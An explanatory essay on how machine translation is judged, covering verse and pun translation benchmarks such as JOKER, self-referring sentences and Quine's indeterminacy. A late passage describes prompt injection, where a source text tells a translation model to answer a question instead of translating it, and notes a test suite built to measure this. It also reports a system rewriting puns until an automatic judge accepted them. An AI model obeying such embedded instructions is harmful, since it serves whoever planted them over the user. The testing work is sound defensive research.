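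Gemini's overall scores correspond to 3.6 in English and 3.5 in German on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is "average" and 4 is "good". Neither this study nor Klumpp's tested a model released in 2026.

Gemini comes first in English whatever the weights, because it leads on both qualities. The order of GPT-5 and DeepSeek depends on α. With equal weights, GPT-5 is ahead by 0.002. DeepSeek overtakes it when α is above about 0.54, and at α = 0.6 DeepSeek scores 0.554 and GPT-5 scores 0.550. A reader who gives accuracy slightly more weight than Jiao and Sun do would therefore rank DeepSeek above GPT-5.

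Two English translations of a stanza about a rainbow show the same choice. Gemini's was accurate and vivid but had no rhyme scheme, while DeepSeek's rhymed, though DeepSeek failed to recognise the word for "rainbow".

Smaller decisions in the formula also affect the scores. A correct synonym counts as an error if the specialist didn't list it. A poem with no repeated lines gets zero for repetition, so even a perfect translation of it can't score above two thirds for literariness.

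### Do automatic judges agree with experts?

To test their formula, Jiao and Sun asked three translation researchers who specialise in the *Shijing* to score the models' versions of 60 poems. Across individual English translations, the formula's overall score had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.18 for COMET and 0.16 for BLEU. The German results were similar.

The formula's advantage is large, but part of it comes from the instructions given to the experts. To get full marks for literariness, a translation needed "a strong sense of rhyme" and had to reproduce the original's form and imagery, which is largely what the formula rewards. An expert who thinks ancient Chinese poems sound better in unrhymed English would have had to set that opinion aside. The test shows that a program can apply a shared definition of good verse translation quite reliably, but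 not whether poets or literary translators would accept that definition. The three judges were researchers from the project's own group.

Gemini also helped rate its own translations. To check whether the formula depended on this, Jiao and Sun used Qwen3-14B for the rating instead, and the formula still agreed with the experts much better than the older metrics did.

Language models have done less well when they judge poetry translations without such help. *Poller* (2026) reports that GPT-4 often gave poem translations full or nearly full marks, and concludes that it is unsuitable for judging them. In *What is the Best Way for ChatGPT to Translate Poetry?* (2024), GPT-4 gave high marks to a new method for improving GPT-4's own translations. But when asked to pick the most poetic sentence in each of ten English poems, it got only two right.

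Language models may also judge some aspects of poetry better than others. *Benchmarking LLMs for Translating Classical Chinese Poetry* used a GPT-4-based metric and found that existing models fell short of the task's requirements. According to Jiao and Sun, the metric's ratings matched people's most closely on aesthetic quality and less closely on sound and form. This supports their decision to count rhymes with an ordinary program.

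Some researchers check automatic judges only against one another. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) used four language models, which agreed on 88.9% of comparisons between translation systems. For individual translations, the correlations between judges ranged from 0.36 to 0.62, so if ties are ignored, two judges put between 68% and 81% of pairs in the same order. The paper takes this agreement as confirmation that the scores reflect real differences in quality, but judges with the same bias would also agree. One possible example is a model's tendency to favour its own output, which studies of literary translation rarely check for, according to *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026). The same paper cites a review of literary translation by language models, in which metrics that count shared words broadly agreed with experts or readers in only one of seven studies.

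The most encouraging result for automatic judges comes from ranking original poems rather than translations. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Opus rank 90 poems by comparing them in small random batches. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with one based on where the poems had been published, while the best result from human non-experts was 0.38. Ranking poems in batches may therefore work better than asking for a mark out of five, since a judge can't give every poem in a batch first place. But a judge of translations has to recognise a good poem and also decide how much of the original it must keep.

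## What counts as translating a pun?

A pun is a word or phrase that suggests two meanings, either because it has two senses or because it sounds like something else. In Lewis Carroll's *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (1865), the Mock Turtle describes his old schoolmaster, a turtle whom the pupils called Tortoise. When Alice asks why, the Mock Turtle answers, "We called him Tortoise because he taught us." In many English accents "tortoise" and "taught us" sound the same, so the same sounds can mean either the animal or what the schoolmaster did.

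To keep all of this in French, a translator needs a word for a tortoise that also sounds like a remark about teaching. The French word is "tortue", which sounds nothing like "il nous enseignait" ("he taught us"). There is no reason it should, since words' sounds and meanings are linked mostly by historical accident. Alice's question is also hard to translate, because "tortue" covers both turtles and tortoises, so in a literal French version she asks why the pupils call a tortue "Tortue".

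Related languages sometimes share a double meaning. "I used to be a banker but I lost interest" also works in French, because "intérêt" has the same two senses as "interest". This happens less often between distant languages. *Don't Trust ChatGPT when Your Question is not in English* (2023) gives the example of "bat", for which Chinese has one word for the animal and another for the sports equipment.

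Exact matches in sound are rare even within one language. According to research cited in *Words at Play* (2026), homophones make up only 2–3% of English vocabulary, but a four-letter word has on average about ten others that sound similar. Translators therefore have a better chance with near matches. *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions* (Taylor, Brikman and Awate, 2026) describes a program that looks for them. For each of 4,061 English puns, the program collected French words and expressions related to the pun's two meanings, then searched for pairs that sounded alike.

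The program found a pair linking both meanings for 31.7% of the puns. When it also accepted pairs related to only one of the meanings, the figure rose to 50.8%. Nearly 90% of the pairs were only similar in sound. A better search might find more, since the team's previous program had found links for 14% of its puns.

### What translators did with the tortoise

In Henri Bué's 1869 French version, the pupils call their teacher "Chélonée", a scholarly name for a sea turtle, because everyone who saw her exclaimed "Quel long nez!" ("What a long nose!"), which sounds almost the same. Bué keeps the animal and a joke based on sound, but the name no longer has anything to do with teaching.

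Antonie Zimmermann's German version, from the same year, calls the teacher "Mamsell Schalthier". The name means "shelled animal" and sounds like "schalt hier", or "scolded here". The Mock Turtle explains that she scolded here and scolded there every day. This is closer to Carroll because a teacher might at least scold in class.

A literal French version, "Nous l'appelions Tortue parce qu'il nous enseignait", keeps the animal and the teaching but loses the joke. It also damages the next line, in which the Mock Turtle tells Alice, "Really you are very dull!", because he is scolding her for missing a pun that the literal French doesn't contain.

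Bué took a similar liberty elsewhere in the book. Alice says that the earth takes twenty-four hours to turn on its axis, and the Duchess replies, "Talking of axes, chop off her head!" The French word for an axe is "hache", which doesn't sound like "axe", the French word for an axis. In Bué's version, which Futility Closet's *sharp wit* (2018) reprints, the earth takes twenty-four hours to make its "révolution", and the Duchess takes this as talk of making revolutions. Bué keeps the twenty-four hours and the beheading but drops the axe. The writer Victor Proetz called this "not translation by word, but translation by change of word".

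### Eight methods and three tests

Dirk Delabastita, a translation scholar, compared published translations with their originals and identified eight ways of dealing with a pun. *Overview of the CLEF 2022 JOKER Task 3* (Ermakova, Regattin and colleagues, 2022) lists them in full. The table combines two of them, puns that replace plain text and puns in newly added text. For each method, it shows whether the passage keeps the source's meaning, whether it contains a joke, and how a word-matching score such as BLEU would treat it if the reference translation contained a pun.

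| Method | Example for the tortoise | Meaning kept? | Joke present? | Word-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pun to pun | "Tortue, parce qu'il nous torturait" ("because he tortured us") | partly | yes | low, unless the reference has the same pun |
| Pun to plain text | "Tortue, parce qu'il nous enseignait" | yes | no | often high, if most other words match |
| Related device | "Tortue, car elle était têtue" ("because she was stubborn") | partly | only if a rhyme counts | low, unless the reference has the same rhyme |
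| Omission | no explanation of the name | no | no | zero for the missing passage |
| Copying the original pun | the English sentence in a French book | only for readers of English | only for readers of English | near zero |
| New pun elsewhere | plain text here, a pun where Carroll has none | yes here, perhaps not there | only if the judge reads both passages | lower where the new pun replaces or adds words |
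| Note | plain text and a footnote about "taught us" | yes | no, only an explanation | lower, because of the added words |

Translators can combine these methods, for example by translating a line without its pun, explaining the pun in a footnote and adding another pun on the next page. They also use the less obvious ones. ESF Connected's *conlang excursions 2* (2021), an essay by a translator of *Alice* into the invented language Elefen, reports that an Esperanto version leaves out Carroll's passage about the porpoise. The Elefen translator changed a whiting into a squid to save a different joke.

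A translator who moves a pun elsewhere in the text gets no credit for it on a test scored one sentence at a time. Ermakova and colleagues recognized this in 2022 and argued that a useful pun-translating machine should eventually handle all of Delabastita's methods, because human translators often abandon any close correspondence between the two texts. But their own competition has mostly tested the first method.

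### The JOKER evaluations

JOKER, which began in 2022, is a series of competitions in understanding and translating humour. It belongs to CLEF, the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum, where research teams run their systems on the same data. JOKER's English puns come mainly from an earlier collection of short jokes. To obtain French versions, the organisers held a contest in which 47 people submitted 3,950 translations of 500 puns. One French version in the training data turns "My name is Wade and I'm in swimming pool maintenance" into a joke about a man named Jacques Ouzy, whose name sounds like "jacuzzi".

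Three translation students, all native speakers of French, judged 9,513 different machine translations in 2022. They first set aside those with nonsense or errors in grammar or vocabulary. For the rest, they recorded several things, including whether the translation kept the original meaning and whether a general audience would recognise the wordplay. They didn't count a French sentence in which Tom says "cyniquement" that he will never abandon his dogs, because readers would get the pun only if they knew that "cynic" comes from the Greek word for a dog.

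DeepL kept the sense of 81% of the puns but produced recognisable wordplay for only 14%. Ermakova and colleagues attribute most of the successful wordplay to luck, because a literal translation happened to have the same double meaning in French.

By 2025 the definition of success was simpler. A translation had to keep the meaning at least partly and contain wordplay. The results so far for English to French are:

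| Year | What people judged | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9,513 translations | 13% overall |
| 2023 | systems' translations of the test puns | 6% for the best system |
| 2024 | none, only automatic scores | not measured |
| 2025 | 1,297 translations of 50 puns | 37.5% overall, 88% for the best system |
| 2026 | not finished when participants described their systems | not yet known |

Ermakova, Bosser and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 figure in *Overview of the CLEF 2024 JOKER Task 3*, along with a best result of 18% for Spanish. For 2024, they scored translations of 376 puns against 832 human versions. The 2026 competition again includes both French and Spanish (Ermakova, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026, *CLEF 2026 JOKER Track Humour Detection, Search, and Translation*).

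The rise from 13% to 37.5% is weak evidence of progress. Teams entered the same freely available model, Helsinki's opus-mt-en-fr, in both years. It produced recognisable wordplay for 13% of the puns in 2022, but succeeded on 19 of 50, or 38%, in 2025, even though it also had to keep the meaning. The 50 puns were probably easier, or the 2025 judge more generous. Nor is it fair to compare the machines with people, who succeeded on 90% of their translations in the 2022 contest, because contestants could skip puns and most did.

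Comparisons within 2025 are safer because one judge, a translation student specialising in wordplay, assessed all the outputs (Ermakova, Bosser and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the CLEF 2025 JOKER Task 2*). The best system succeeded on 37 of the 42 outputs assessed, which the overview lists as 74% because it divides by all 50 puns. The next team's best system, Argos Translate, succeeded on 26 of 50.

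Taylor, Herbert and Sana's winning system, described in *Pun Intended* (2026), follows a rule of the translator Peter Low: "If a joke is not translated as a joke, the translation is bad."

1. A language model finds the punning word and lists synonyms for each of its two meanings.
2. Another model translates the lists into French.
3. A program looks for French words close in meaning to one list and close in sound to the other.
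4. A language model writes a French pun, using these words as suggestions.
5. Four automatic judges score it and suggest changes, for up to five rounds.

One of the puns was "'That makes 144,' said Tom, grossly", which works because a gross is 144. The system wrote "Ça fait douze au carré" ("That makes twelve squared") and had Tom say it "carrément", which means "bluntly" but contains "carré", the French for "square". The French version keeps the number but replaces the original pun with a new one on it.

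### Automatic scores and judges

This system ranked 41st by BLEU score, since a new joke usually needs new words. The system with the highest BLEU score succeeded on only 21 of 50 puns.

The organisers have tried a different automatic check, which tests whether the machine's text contains any of the words that annotators marked as carrying the pun in human translations. Across the 2025 systems, its results correlated well with the human judge's (0.84), and Ermakova and colleagues suggest it as a cheap substitute for human evaluation. But it found a match in only 9% of the winning system's translations, since a good pun can use a word that no human translator chose. Of the 1,682 test puns, 1,252 had only one human translation to match.

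The correlation is probably due largely to the very good and very bad systems. The check was less reliable for those in the middle. The Helsinki model had more matches than Argos Translate (113 to 109) but fewer successes (19 to 26).

Language models have trouble with this task too. The winning team also entered a simpler system, in which OpenAI's o4-mini kept rewriting a translation until Gemini 2.5 Flash classified it as containing a pun. The team's original competition paper, *Pun Intended* (2025), reports that every translation passed Gemini's check within ten retries. The human judge accepted 12 of 42. Part of the gap arises because the human also required the translation to preserve the meaning. Some of the rest is probably over-optimisation, even though Gemini had been right on over 99% of the examples in an earlier test. *Pun Unintended* (2025) points to a possible weakness, since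 models are worse at rejecting a fake pun when it differs from a real one by a single word.

Benchmarks for other languages and media are appearing. Pun2Pun (2025), by Yiran Rex Ma and colleagues, covers both written and visual puns. It tests translation between Chinese and English, where systems can rely less on shared words such as "interest". APUN-Bench, the benchmark in *Words at Play*, tests whether models understand spoken puns, which a translator has to do first. Most models recognised puns more often than the 50% expected by chance and could roughly locate more than half of the puns, but they had more trouble working out the two meanings.

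### Passing the test without being funny

A translation can satisfy both of JOKER's conditions and still not amuse anyone. The pun "Volts – the dance you perform after an electric shock" plays on "waltz", and only one output in 2025 counted as a successful translation of it. Translated back into English, that output reads, "In English, the verb 'voltige' means a dance after an electric shock." The French word "voltige" means acrobatics and contains "volt", so the output has wordplay and roughly the right sense, but it sounds like a mistaken dictionary entry.

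In 2022 the judges recorded whether a translation was much funnier or much less funny than its source. This comparison makes sense, because a faithful translation of a feeble joke should be feeble too. Ermakova and colleagues called the category "necessarily subjective", and the 2025 evaluation covered only meaning and wordplay. The 2022 data suggest why the category was hard to use. At least 900 of DeepL's translations had no recognisable pun but also no marked change in humour, so either many of the originals weren't funny or the judges didn't apply the category consistently.

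The organisers defend counting wordplay mainly by pointing out that removing a pun can make a text meaningless, not just less funny. They give another example from *Alice*, where the Gryphon says that lessons have that name because they "lessen from day to day". A published French version uses "cours" ("lessons") and "courts" ("short"), which sound the same. A machine's literal version says that lessons are called "leçons" because they diminish, which doesn't explain the name. This argument is good for Carroll's dialogue but less convincing for a one-line joke whose only purpose is to be funny.

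Taylor, Brikman and Awate's 2026 system does consider how funny a translation is, but it ranks translations instead of scoring them. Language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rank competing French versions for humor as a comedian, wordplay as a linguist, natural French as an editor, and closeness to the joke's intent as a translator. The program then combines the rankings. Nobody can yet tell how well this works, because the judges are language models too. The search for similar-sounding words seems to have contributed little to the final choices, since only 141 of the 4,061 selected translations used a pair it had found.

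The opposite problem is a good joke that has little to do with the source. In 2025 the judge found 80 translations that contained wordplay but had lost the original meaning. "The scientist had trouble reducing the liquid, he just couldn't concentrate" became a French joke about a brewer who can't keep the foam on his beer, although he "se fait mousser", which means "boasts" but literally "makes himself foam". JOKER rejects this translation because it drops the scientist, the liquid and the failure to concentrate.

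It is harder to say how much a translator may change. JOKER accepts translations that keep the meaning "partially". Of the 1,297 translations in 2025, 464 kept the meaning fully and 145 partly, and 487 of these 609 also contained wordplay, a success rate of 37.5%. If only full preservation counted, the rate would be between 26% and 36%. Bué's teacher with the long nose would probably pass under the present rule but fail under the stricter one.

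## What counts as translating a sentence about itself?

A sentence about itself can become false in translation even when every word is translated correctly. "This sentence is in English" is true, but any French reader can see that its word-for-word translation, "Cette phrase est en anglais", is false because the sentence is in French.

Translators meet milder versions of this problem in ordinary work. If a website has the line "This page is in English", its French version should have "Cette page est en français". But if a contract contains "This agreement is in English", the French translator should probably keep "en anglais", because the reader needs to know the language of the version the parties signed.

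### Using a word and talking about it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Red is a colour" uses the word "red" to talk about a colour. "The word 'red' has three letters" mentions it, meaning the sentence is about the word itself. Writers usually put a mentioned word in quotation marks, but speakers have no such signal.

Translators replace the words that a text uses. When a text mentions a word, they have to decide whether to replace it:

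| Translation | Word it is about | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Le mot « red » a trois lettres | red | yes |
| Le mot « rouge » a trois lettres | rouge | no |
| Le mot « rouge » a cinq lettres ("has five letters") | rouge | yes |
| Das Wort „rot“ hat drei Buchstaben (German) | rot | yes |

An English textbook for French pupils needs the version that keeps "red", while a spelling book for French children needs "rouge" and "cinq". In German, "rot" also has three letters, but the translated sentence is still about a different word. Someone who checked only that the number was the same and the sentence was still true would miss the change.

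In 1937 the philosopher C. H. Langford suggested using translation to test whether a text uses a word or talks about it. Wertheimer (2008), in *The Paradox of Translation*, objects that a translator may have to know the answer before translating. For example, if someone writes "Red has three letters" without quotation marks around "Red", a translator who doesn't realise the sentence is about the word will produce "Le rouge a trois lettres", which is a false statement about a colour.

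### Three properties that conflict

A translator of "This sentence is in English" might want to keep three things: that the sentence is about itself, that it describes its subject as English, and that it is true. Each of these French versions keeps two of them:

| French version | About itself? | Describes its subject as English? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cette phrase est en anglais | yes | yes | no |
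| Cette phrase est en français | yes | no | yes |
| La phrase « This sentence is in English » est en anglais | no | yes | yes |

No translation can keep all three. If a French sentence is about itself and describes itself as English, the description is false. The same argument works for every other target language. Marot's poem is different, because a brilliant translator might still find a rhyme without losing any meaning.

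The conflict disappears if the description is also true of the translation. "This sentence contains a verb" becomes "Cette phrase contient un verbe", which is also about itself, makes the same kind of claim and is true. But the subject has changed from an English sentence to a French one.

William Hart (1970) and Tyler Burge (1978) pointed out that this change is unavoidable. A translation of a self-referring sentence can keep what the sentence refers to or its self-reference, but not both. *Lost in translation?*, a philosophical paper on proper names, gives the Italian example "Questo enunciato non è un teorema" ("This sentence is not a theorem"). An English version can be about the Italian sentence or about itself. In an informal explanation of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the translator should probably keep the self-reference, because the proof relies on a sentence that is in effect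 about its own unprovability.

The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed in 1979 that any translation of a true sentence must also be true. This rules out "Cette phrase est en anglais", but it doesn't help choose between the other two versions. Kripke also noticed that translators sometimes break his rule for good reasons. American history books report that Patrick Henry said "Give me liberty or give me death!" A French historian may translate those words and keep the quotation marks. If the marks mean that these were Henry's exact words, the French sentence is false. But readers know that Henry spoke English, and they care more about what he meant.

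### Church's translation test

In 1950 the logician Alonzo Church used a strict rule about mentioned words to argue against a theory of belief. According to the theory, "Pierre believes that snow is white" relates Pierre to the English sentence "Snow is white". Church thought that people believe propositions instead, which are contents that don't belong to any language. Felappi (2014), in *In Defence of Sententialism*, restates his argument with Italian translations:

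1. If the theory is right, "Pierre believes that snow is white" means the same as "Pierre believes 'Snow is white'".
2. The Italian translations are "Pierre crede che la neve è bianca" and "Pierre crede 'Snow is white'". The quoted words stay in English.
3. If the two English sentences mean the same, their Italian translations must mean the same too.
4. An Italian who knows no English can learn what Pierre believes from "Pierre crede che la neve è bianca", but not from "Pierre crede 'Snow is white'". So the two Italian sentences have different meanings.
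5. The theory is therefore wrong.

The argument depends heavily on step 2. If the translator could write "Pierre crede 'La neve è bianca'", the Italian reader would learn what Pierre believes from both sentences. Felappi notes that Church gives no reason for excluding this version. Church could have said that it is about an Italian sentence, whereas the original is about an English one. But this assumes that a translation must refer to the same things as the original, which a critic can reject.

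Burge rejected it in *Self-Reference and Translation* (1978). He held that belief reports refer to themselves. If they do, no translation can keep both what they refer to and their self-reference. He argued that the best translation keeps the self-reference, so the Italian sentence may refer to something different from the English one. Felappi finds this unnecessarily complicated and points out that "Pierre believes that snow is white" doesn't look like a sentence about itself.

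Published translations support Burge's point that translation sometimes doesn't preserve reference. The philosopher Gottlob Frege contrasts two German sentences about the morning star and the evening star, which are both the planet Venus. He puts the sentences in quotation marks, so Church's rule would leave them in German, but according to *Lost in translation?*, the published translations all translate them. An English reader who knew no German would otherwise miss Frege's point.

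Another philosopher, Nathan Salmon, defended Church by distinguishing two kinds of translation. A semantic translation keeps exactly what the original expresses, so it leaves Frege's examples in German. A pragmatic translation conveys the point and may change what the sentences refer to. Translators usually produce the pragmatic kind, but given this distinction, that is not evidence against Church.

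This reply makes Church's rule hard to refute but less relevant to anyone who wants to specify "translate" for a machine. Most people who ask for an English version of Frege want to follow the argument. Peter Hanks (2015) also doubts that one can separate meaning from translators' habits so neatly. The English name for Ελλάδα is "Greece", not the more similar-sounding "Hellas", because translators and bilinguals follow a convention, and Hanks thinks this convention is a fact about meaning.

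Wertheimer objects to Church's rule because of how it treats the sentence "'Red' means red". An English speaker would find it hard to imagine how this could be false. Under Church's rule, the German translation is "'Red' heisst rot", which states an ordinary fact about English that a German might not know. Church concluded that the English original must also state an ordinary fact, one that people could discover only by studying the language. Wertheimer compares Church's argument to Zeno's argument that nothing can move, which seems sound but leads to a conclusion that seems absurd.

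He adds that nobody could translate Church's own essays while following Church's rule. To show German readers why "'Red' means red" seems undeniable, a translator has to write "'Rot' heisst rot", which the rule forbids.

In her own answer to Church, Felappi accepts his translations but rejects the reasoning in step 4. She observes that people who know a language can't help understanding it, even inside quotation marks. An English speaker who hears "Pierre said: 'La neve è bianca'" learns what Pierre meant if they also know Italian. Otherwise, they learn only which words he used. Both listeners hear the same sentence and fully understand the English part, so a difference in what people learn from a sentence need not come from a difference in what it refers to.

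She supports this with a code in which numbers stand for letters. In this code "red" is 18\*5\*4, so "18\*5\*4 has three letters" is about the same word as before, but readers don't think of the colour until they decode the numbers. Ordinary quotation marks refer to a word by displaying it, so a translator has to choose between keeping the quoted words, which some readers will no longer understand, and replacing them, which changes the reference.

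A translator with room for a longer sentence can avoid the choice by printing both the original word and its translation. "The French word 'rouge' ('red') has five letters" still refers to the French word and tells English readers what it means. Otherwise the user has to state a preference. The user could, for example, ask the translator to replace quoted examples unless the text is about the source language, so that a logic textbook translated into English would have English examples and a French grammar would keep its French ones.

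### A sentence that counts its own letters

Keeping a sentence true in translation can require much larger changes than replacing one quoted word. Lee Sallows, a British engineer, composed sentences that correctly list how often each letter occurs in them. The Dutch writer Rudy Kousbroek struggled to translate one into Dutch, then published a new one. It is a pangram, a text that contains every letter, and it begins "Dit pangram bevat vijf a's, twee b's" ("This pangram contains five a's, two b's") and continues through the alphabet. All 26 of Kousbroek's numbers are correct, and he teasingly suggested that Sallows would have little trouble translating it into English.

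If one translates the Dutch literally, 17 of the 26 numbers become wrong. Sallows built an electronic machine to search for numbers that would work in English, and it found a sentence that begins "This pangram contains four a's, one b". Here are the counts for five letters:

| Letter | Number in Kousbroek's Dutch | Actual count in a literal English version | Number in Sallows's English |
|---|---|---|---|
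| e | 46 | 26 | 30 |
| o | 1 | 18 | 15 |
| s | 24 | 28 | 27 |
| v | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| z | 6 | 1 | 1 |

One can't simply count the letters in the literal version and correct the numbers, because the number words contain letters too. Changing "forty-six e's" to "twenty-six e's" adds an e, which makes 27. Changing it again to "twenty-seven" adds two more, which makes 29. Each correction can also change the counts of other letters.

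Sallows's sentence differs from Kousbroek's in 19 of the 26 numbers. It also has "&" before the last item, since "and" would add an a, an n and a d. In a medicine leaflet, changing even one number could be dangerous, and a program like Amrhein and Sennrich's, which compares the numbers in the two texts, would flag this translation. Yet a reader who wants to know what Kousbroek achieved learns more from Sallows's version than from a literal one, which would be false. A literal version is still useful to someone who wants to know which numbers Kousbroek wrote.

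### Language models and self-reference

Most sentences about themselves are much easier for people than Kousbroek's. *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can handle them too. It contains 200 beginnings, each with one true ending and one false one. For example, "The penultimate word in this sentence is" can end with "is" or "sentence". The correct ending is "is", because "sentence" is next to last only until the ending is added.

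In one task, the researchers checked which ending a model assigned a higher probability. In another, the model judged whether a completed sentence was true. On two measures of this second task, GPT-4 scored 60% and 66%, crowd workers scored 89% and 93%, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 was the only model that did significantly better than chance on every measure the team could apply to it.

Thrush and colleagues tested whether self-reference was the problem by rewriting 95 of the items to be about "the following sentence" instead of "this sentence". Most models did no better. They had trouble with the other skills involved, such as counting words or finding a word's position. GPT-4 scored 1 to 12 points higher on the rewritten items, depending on the measure, but only one of these differences was larger than the margin of error. It also got some answers right for the wrong reasons. In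 one case it overlooked a second digit "1", then reached the correct total by counting the word "one" instead.

Thrush and colleagues ran these tests in January 2024, and newer models may do far better. The tests also covered only understanding. Translating the same sentences requires further decisions:

- "The number of words in this sentence is nine" remains true in a literal French translation, "Le nombre de mots dans cette phrase est neuf", which happens to have nine words as well. The Dutch "Het aantal woorden in deze zin is negen" has only eight, so the translator has to change "negen" to "acht" ("eight").
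- "The penultimate word in this sentence is is" becomes "L'avant-dernier mot de cette phrase est est". Here the translator has to replace the mentioned word as well as the used one. If the last word stayed "is", the French sentence would be false.
- Another item consists of misspelled words, apart from a few at the end, and describes itself that way. A translator has to misspell the French, although a system trained on careful translations may have learned to correct spelling mistakes.

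A program could check the first two by counting words. Checking whether the result still counts as a translation would be harder, since "Cette phrase a cinq mots" ("This sentence has five words") is also a true French sentence about its own length.

### Questions and instructions in the source text

A model can also confuse use with mention when the source text isn't about itself. Suppose a hospital wants an English version of a form with the question "Êtes-vous enceinte ?" The correct output is "Are you pregnant?", because the hospital is mentioning the question, not asking the model. A model that replies "No, I am a language model" has treated the question as if the hospital were using it.

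Kripke's rule about truth can't exclude translating a question as a statement, because questions are neither true nor false. Frege thought that "Is London pretty?" and "London is pretty" express the same thought, but as *Lost in translation?* points out, nobody would accept a French statement as a translation of an English question. A specification therefore has to require that questions be translated as questions and instructions as instructions.

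A program based on a language model usually inserts the source text into a template that contains the user's request, and the model receives everything as one text. The model has to distinguish the instructions from the text it should translate.

Someone can exploit this by writing a source text that imitates the user's instructions, which is known as prompt injection. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) test for this weakness in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*. They take questions from TruthfulQA, a collection made to test whether models answer truthfully, and put an instruction before each question to answer it instead of translating it. The test covers every language pair in WMT's 2024 general translation competition and several forms of attack. A system that works correctly translates the question and doesn't obey the added instruction.

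Measurements on ordinary texts give only a rough idea of how often models make the mistake without an attack. Merx and colleagues found low failure rates for the larger Gemma models, but those rates also include output in the wrong language. Nobody wrote the texts to mislead a model, so the rates don't indicate how well those models would resist an attack.

A simple automatic check is to look for a question mark in the translation of a question. This would catch a short answer such as "No" given instead of a translation, but not an answer that ends with "Can I help with anything else?" The check would also need different rules for different languages, since Greek uses a semicolon as its question mark.

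The rule that a model should translate every instruction in the source text has exceptions. A client may write "Leave the product names in English" at the top of a document as a note to the translator. But the same words could be part of a style guide that the client wants translated. A human translator can usually tell from the context, or ask. With a machine, it is safer for the client to put all instructions in the brief and state that everything in the source text should be translated.

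The model still has to translate the instructions sensibly. If an English company's letter ends with "Please reply in English", the French version should say "en anglais", because the company may not be able to read a French reply. When an exam paper is translated for French pupils, "Write your answers in English" should end with "en français" if the examiners now expect answers in French, but with "en anglais" if the exam tests the pupils' English.

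## How can a translation be checked when nobody knows both languages?

Someone who reads both languages could explain what went wrong in almost every bad translation discussed so far. In 1960 W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has no such help. He arrives among people whose language is unrelated to any he knows, with only their behaviour as evidence. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", tries the word himself when other rabbits appear, and watches whether people agree.

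The answers fit "rabbit" as a translation of "gavagai", but they would also fit "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because wherever there is one of these, there are the others. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether an ear and a foot belong to the same gavagai, but he would first have to translate "same". If he translates it as "part of the same animal as", then "undetached rabbit part" still fits the answers.

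The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this Quine's "argument from below", which concerns what single words refer to. His "argument from above" concerns whole sentences. Quine concluded that two incompatible translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. In his view, more evidence wouldn't settle the choice between them, because no further fact makes one of them correct.

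One reply is that a good interpretation must do more than fit what people say. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) considers how to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given only the physical facts about him. Under a principle of charity, Karl should mostly believe and want what we would in his place. His beliefs and desires should also make sense of his actions. Suppose a dictionary swaps the translations of Karl's words for "take" and "avoid". When Karl says he is taking an aspirin as he swallows it, the dictionary has him saying that he is avoiding it, which doesn't fit his action, so the dictionary fails.

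Lewis's constraints don't rule out the rabbit-part manual, because it makes Karl's beliefs just as true and his actions just as sensible. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the degree is probably not very high. The remaining alternatives may also be harmless in practice. A nurse would withhold the medicine whether the hospital warning was about a patient or about a collection of undetached patient parts. But Lewis's constraints help most when somebody can watch what Karl does, such as what he swallows, and a program that has only his writings lacks that evidence.

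### Two checks that fail

Suppose an unknown language has just four words: "pel" means "patients", "mok" means "take", "rin" means "avoid" and "dus" means "aspirin". All the surviving texts say either "pel mok dus" or "pel rin dus", equally often. English texts on the subject say "Patients take aspirin" or "Patients avoid aspirin", also equally often. From these texts, a system learns a dictionary in which "mok" and "rin" have changed places:

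| Source text | Correct translation | Swapped translation | Swapped translation, turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| pel mok dus | Patients take aspirin | Patients avoid aspirin | pel mok dus |
| pel rin dus | Patients avoid aspirin | Patients take aspirin | pel rin dus |

A round-trip test translates a text into English and back, then compares the result with the original. It would catch a system that answers everything with "It will rain in Paris tomorrow". But a system using the swapped dictionary passes, because translating back reverses the mistake it made when translating into English.

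A fluency test measures only how natural the English is. It would catch a system that copied the source text unchanged, which a round-trip test would miss. But the swapped dictionary passes the fluency test too, because both its sentences are good English, even though each means the opposite of its source.

Counting words can sometimes reveal the swap. Suppose four fifths of the English sentences contain "take" and the rest contain "avoid", and that eight of ten source texts contain "mok". The correct dictionary produces eight sentences with "take" and two with "avoid", which have a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2² in English. The swapped dictionary produces the reverse, which is 4,096 times less likely, at 0.2⁸ × 0.8².

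This check works only if both sets of texts describe similar situations. If the ten source texts came from a ward for people allergic to aspirin, eight of them might contain "rin". The same calculation would then favour the swapped dictionary by a factor of 4,096.

### Learning from unmatched texts

Unsupervised translation systems learn from separate texts in two languages, without translated pairs, and their training relies on much the same checks. A common approach starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways, and looks for a simple transformation, such as a rotation, that fits one language onto the other. Wang (2023) reports in *Accessing Higher Dimensions for Unsupervised Word Translation* that all previous successful methods for single words used short embeddings or pretraining. Wang's method can also use longer embeddings, which keep information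 that short ones lose. Neither short nor long embeddings would help with the aspirin texts, because "mok" and "rin" occur in identical contexts.

Back-translation, another widely used technique, turns the round trip into a training exercise:

1. The current system translates an English sentence into rough French.
2. A system working in the other direction trains to recover the original English from the rough French.
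3. The two directions change roles, starting from real French sentences.
4. The cycle repeats with the improved systems.

The systems also learn from ordinary texts what natural English and French look like. Training therefore favours output that is fluent and can be translated back into the original text, and the swapped dictionary would fully meet both criteria.

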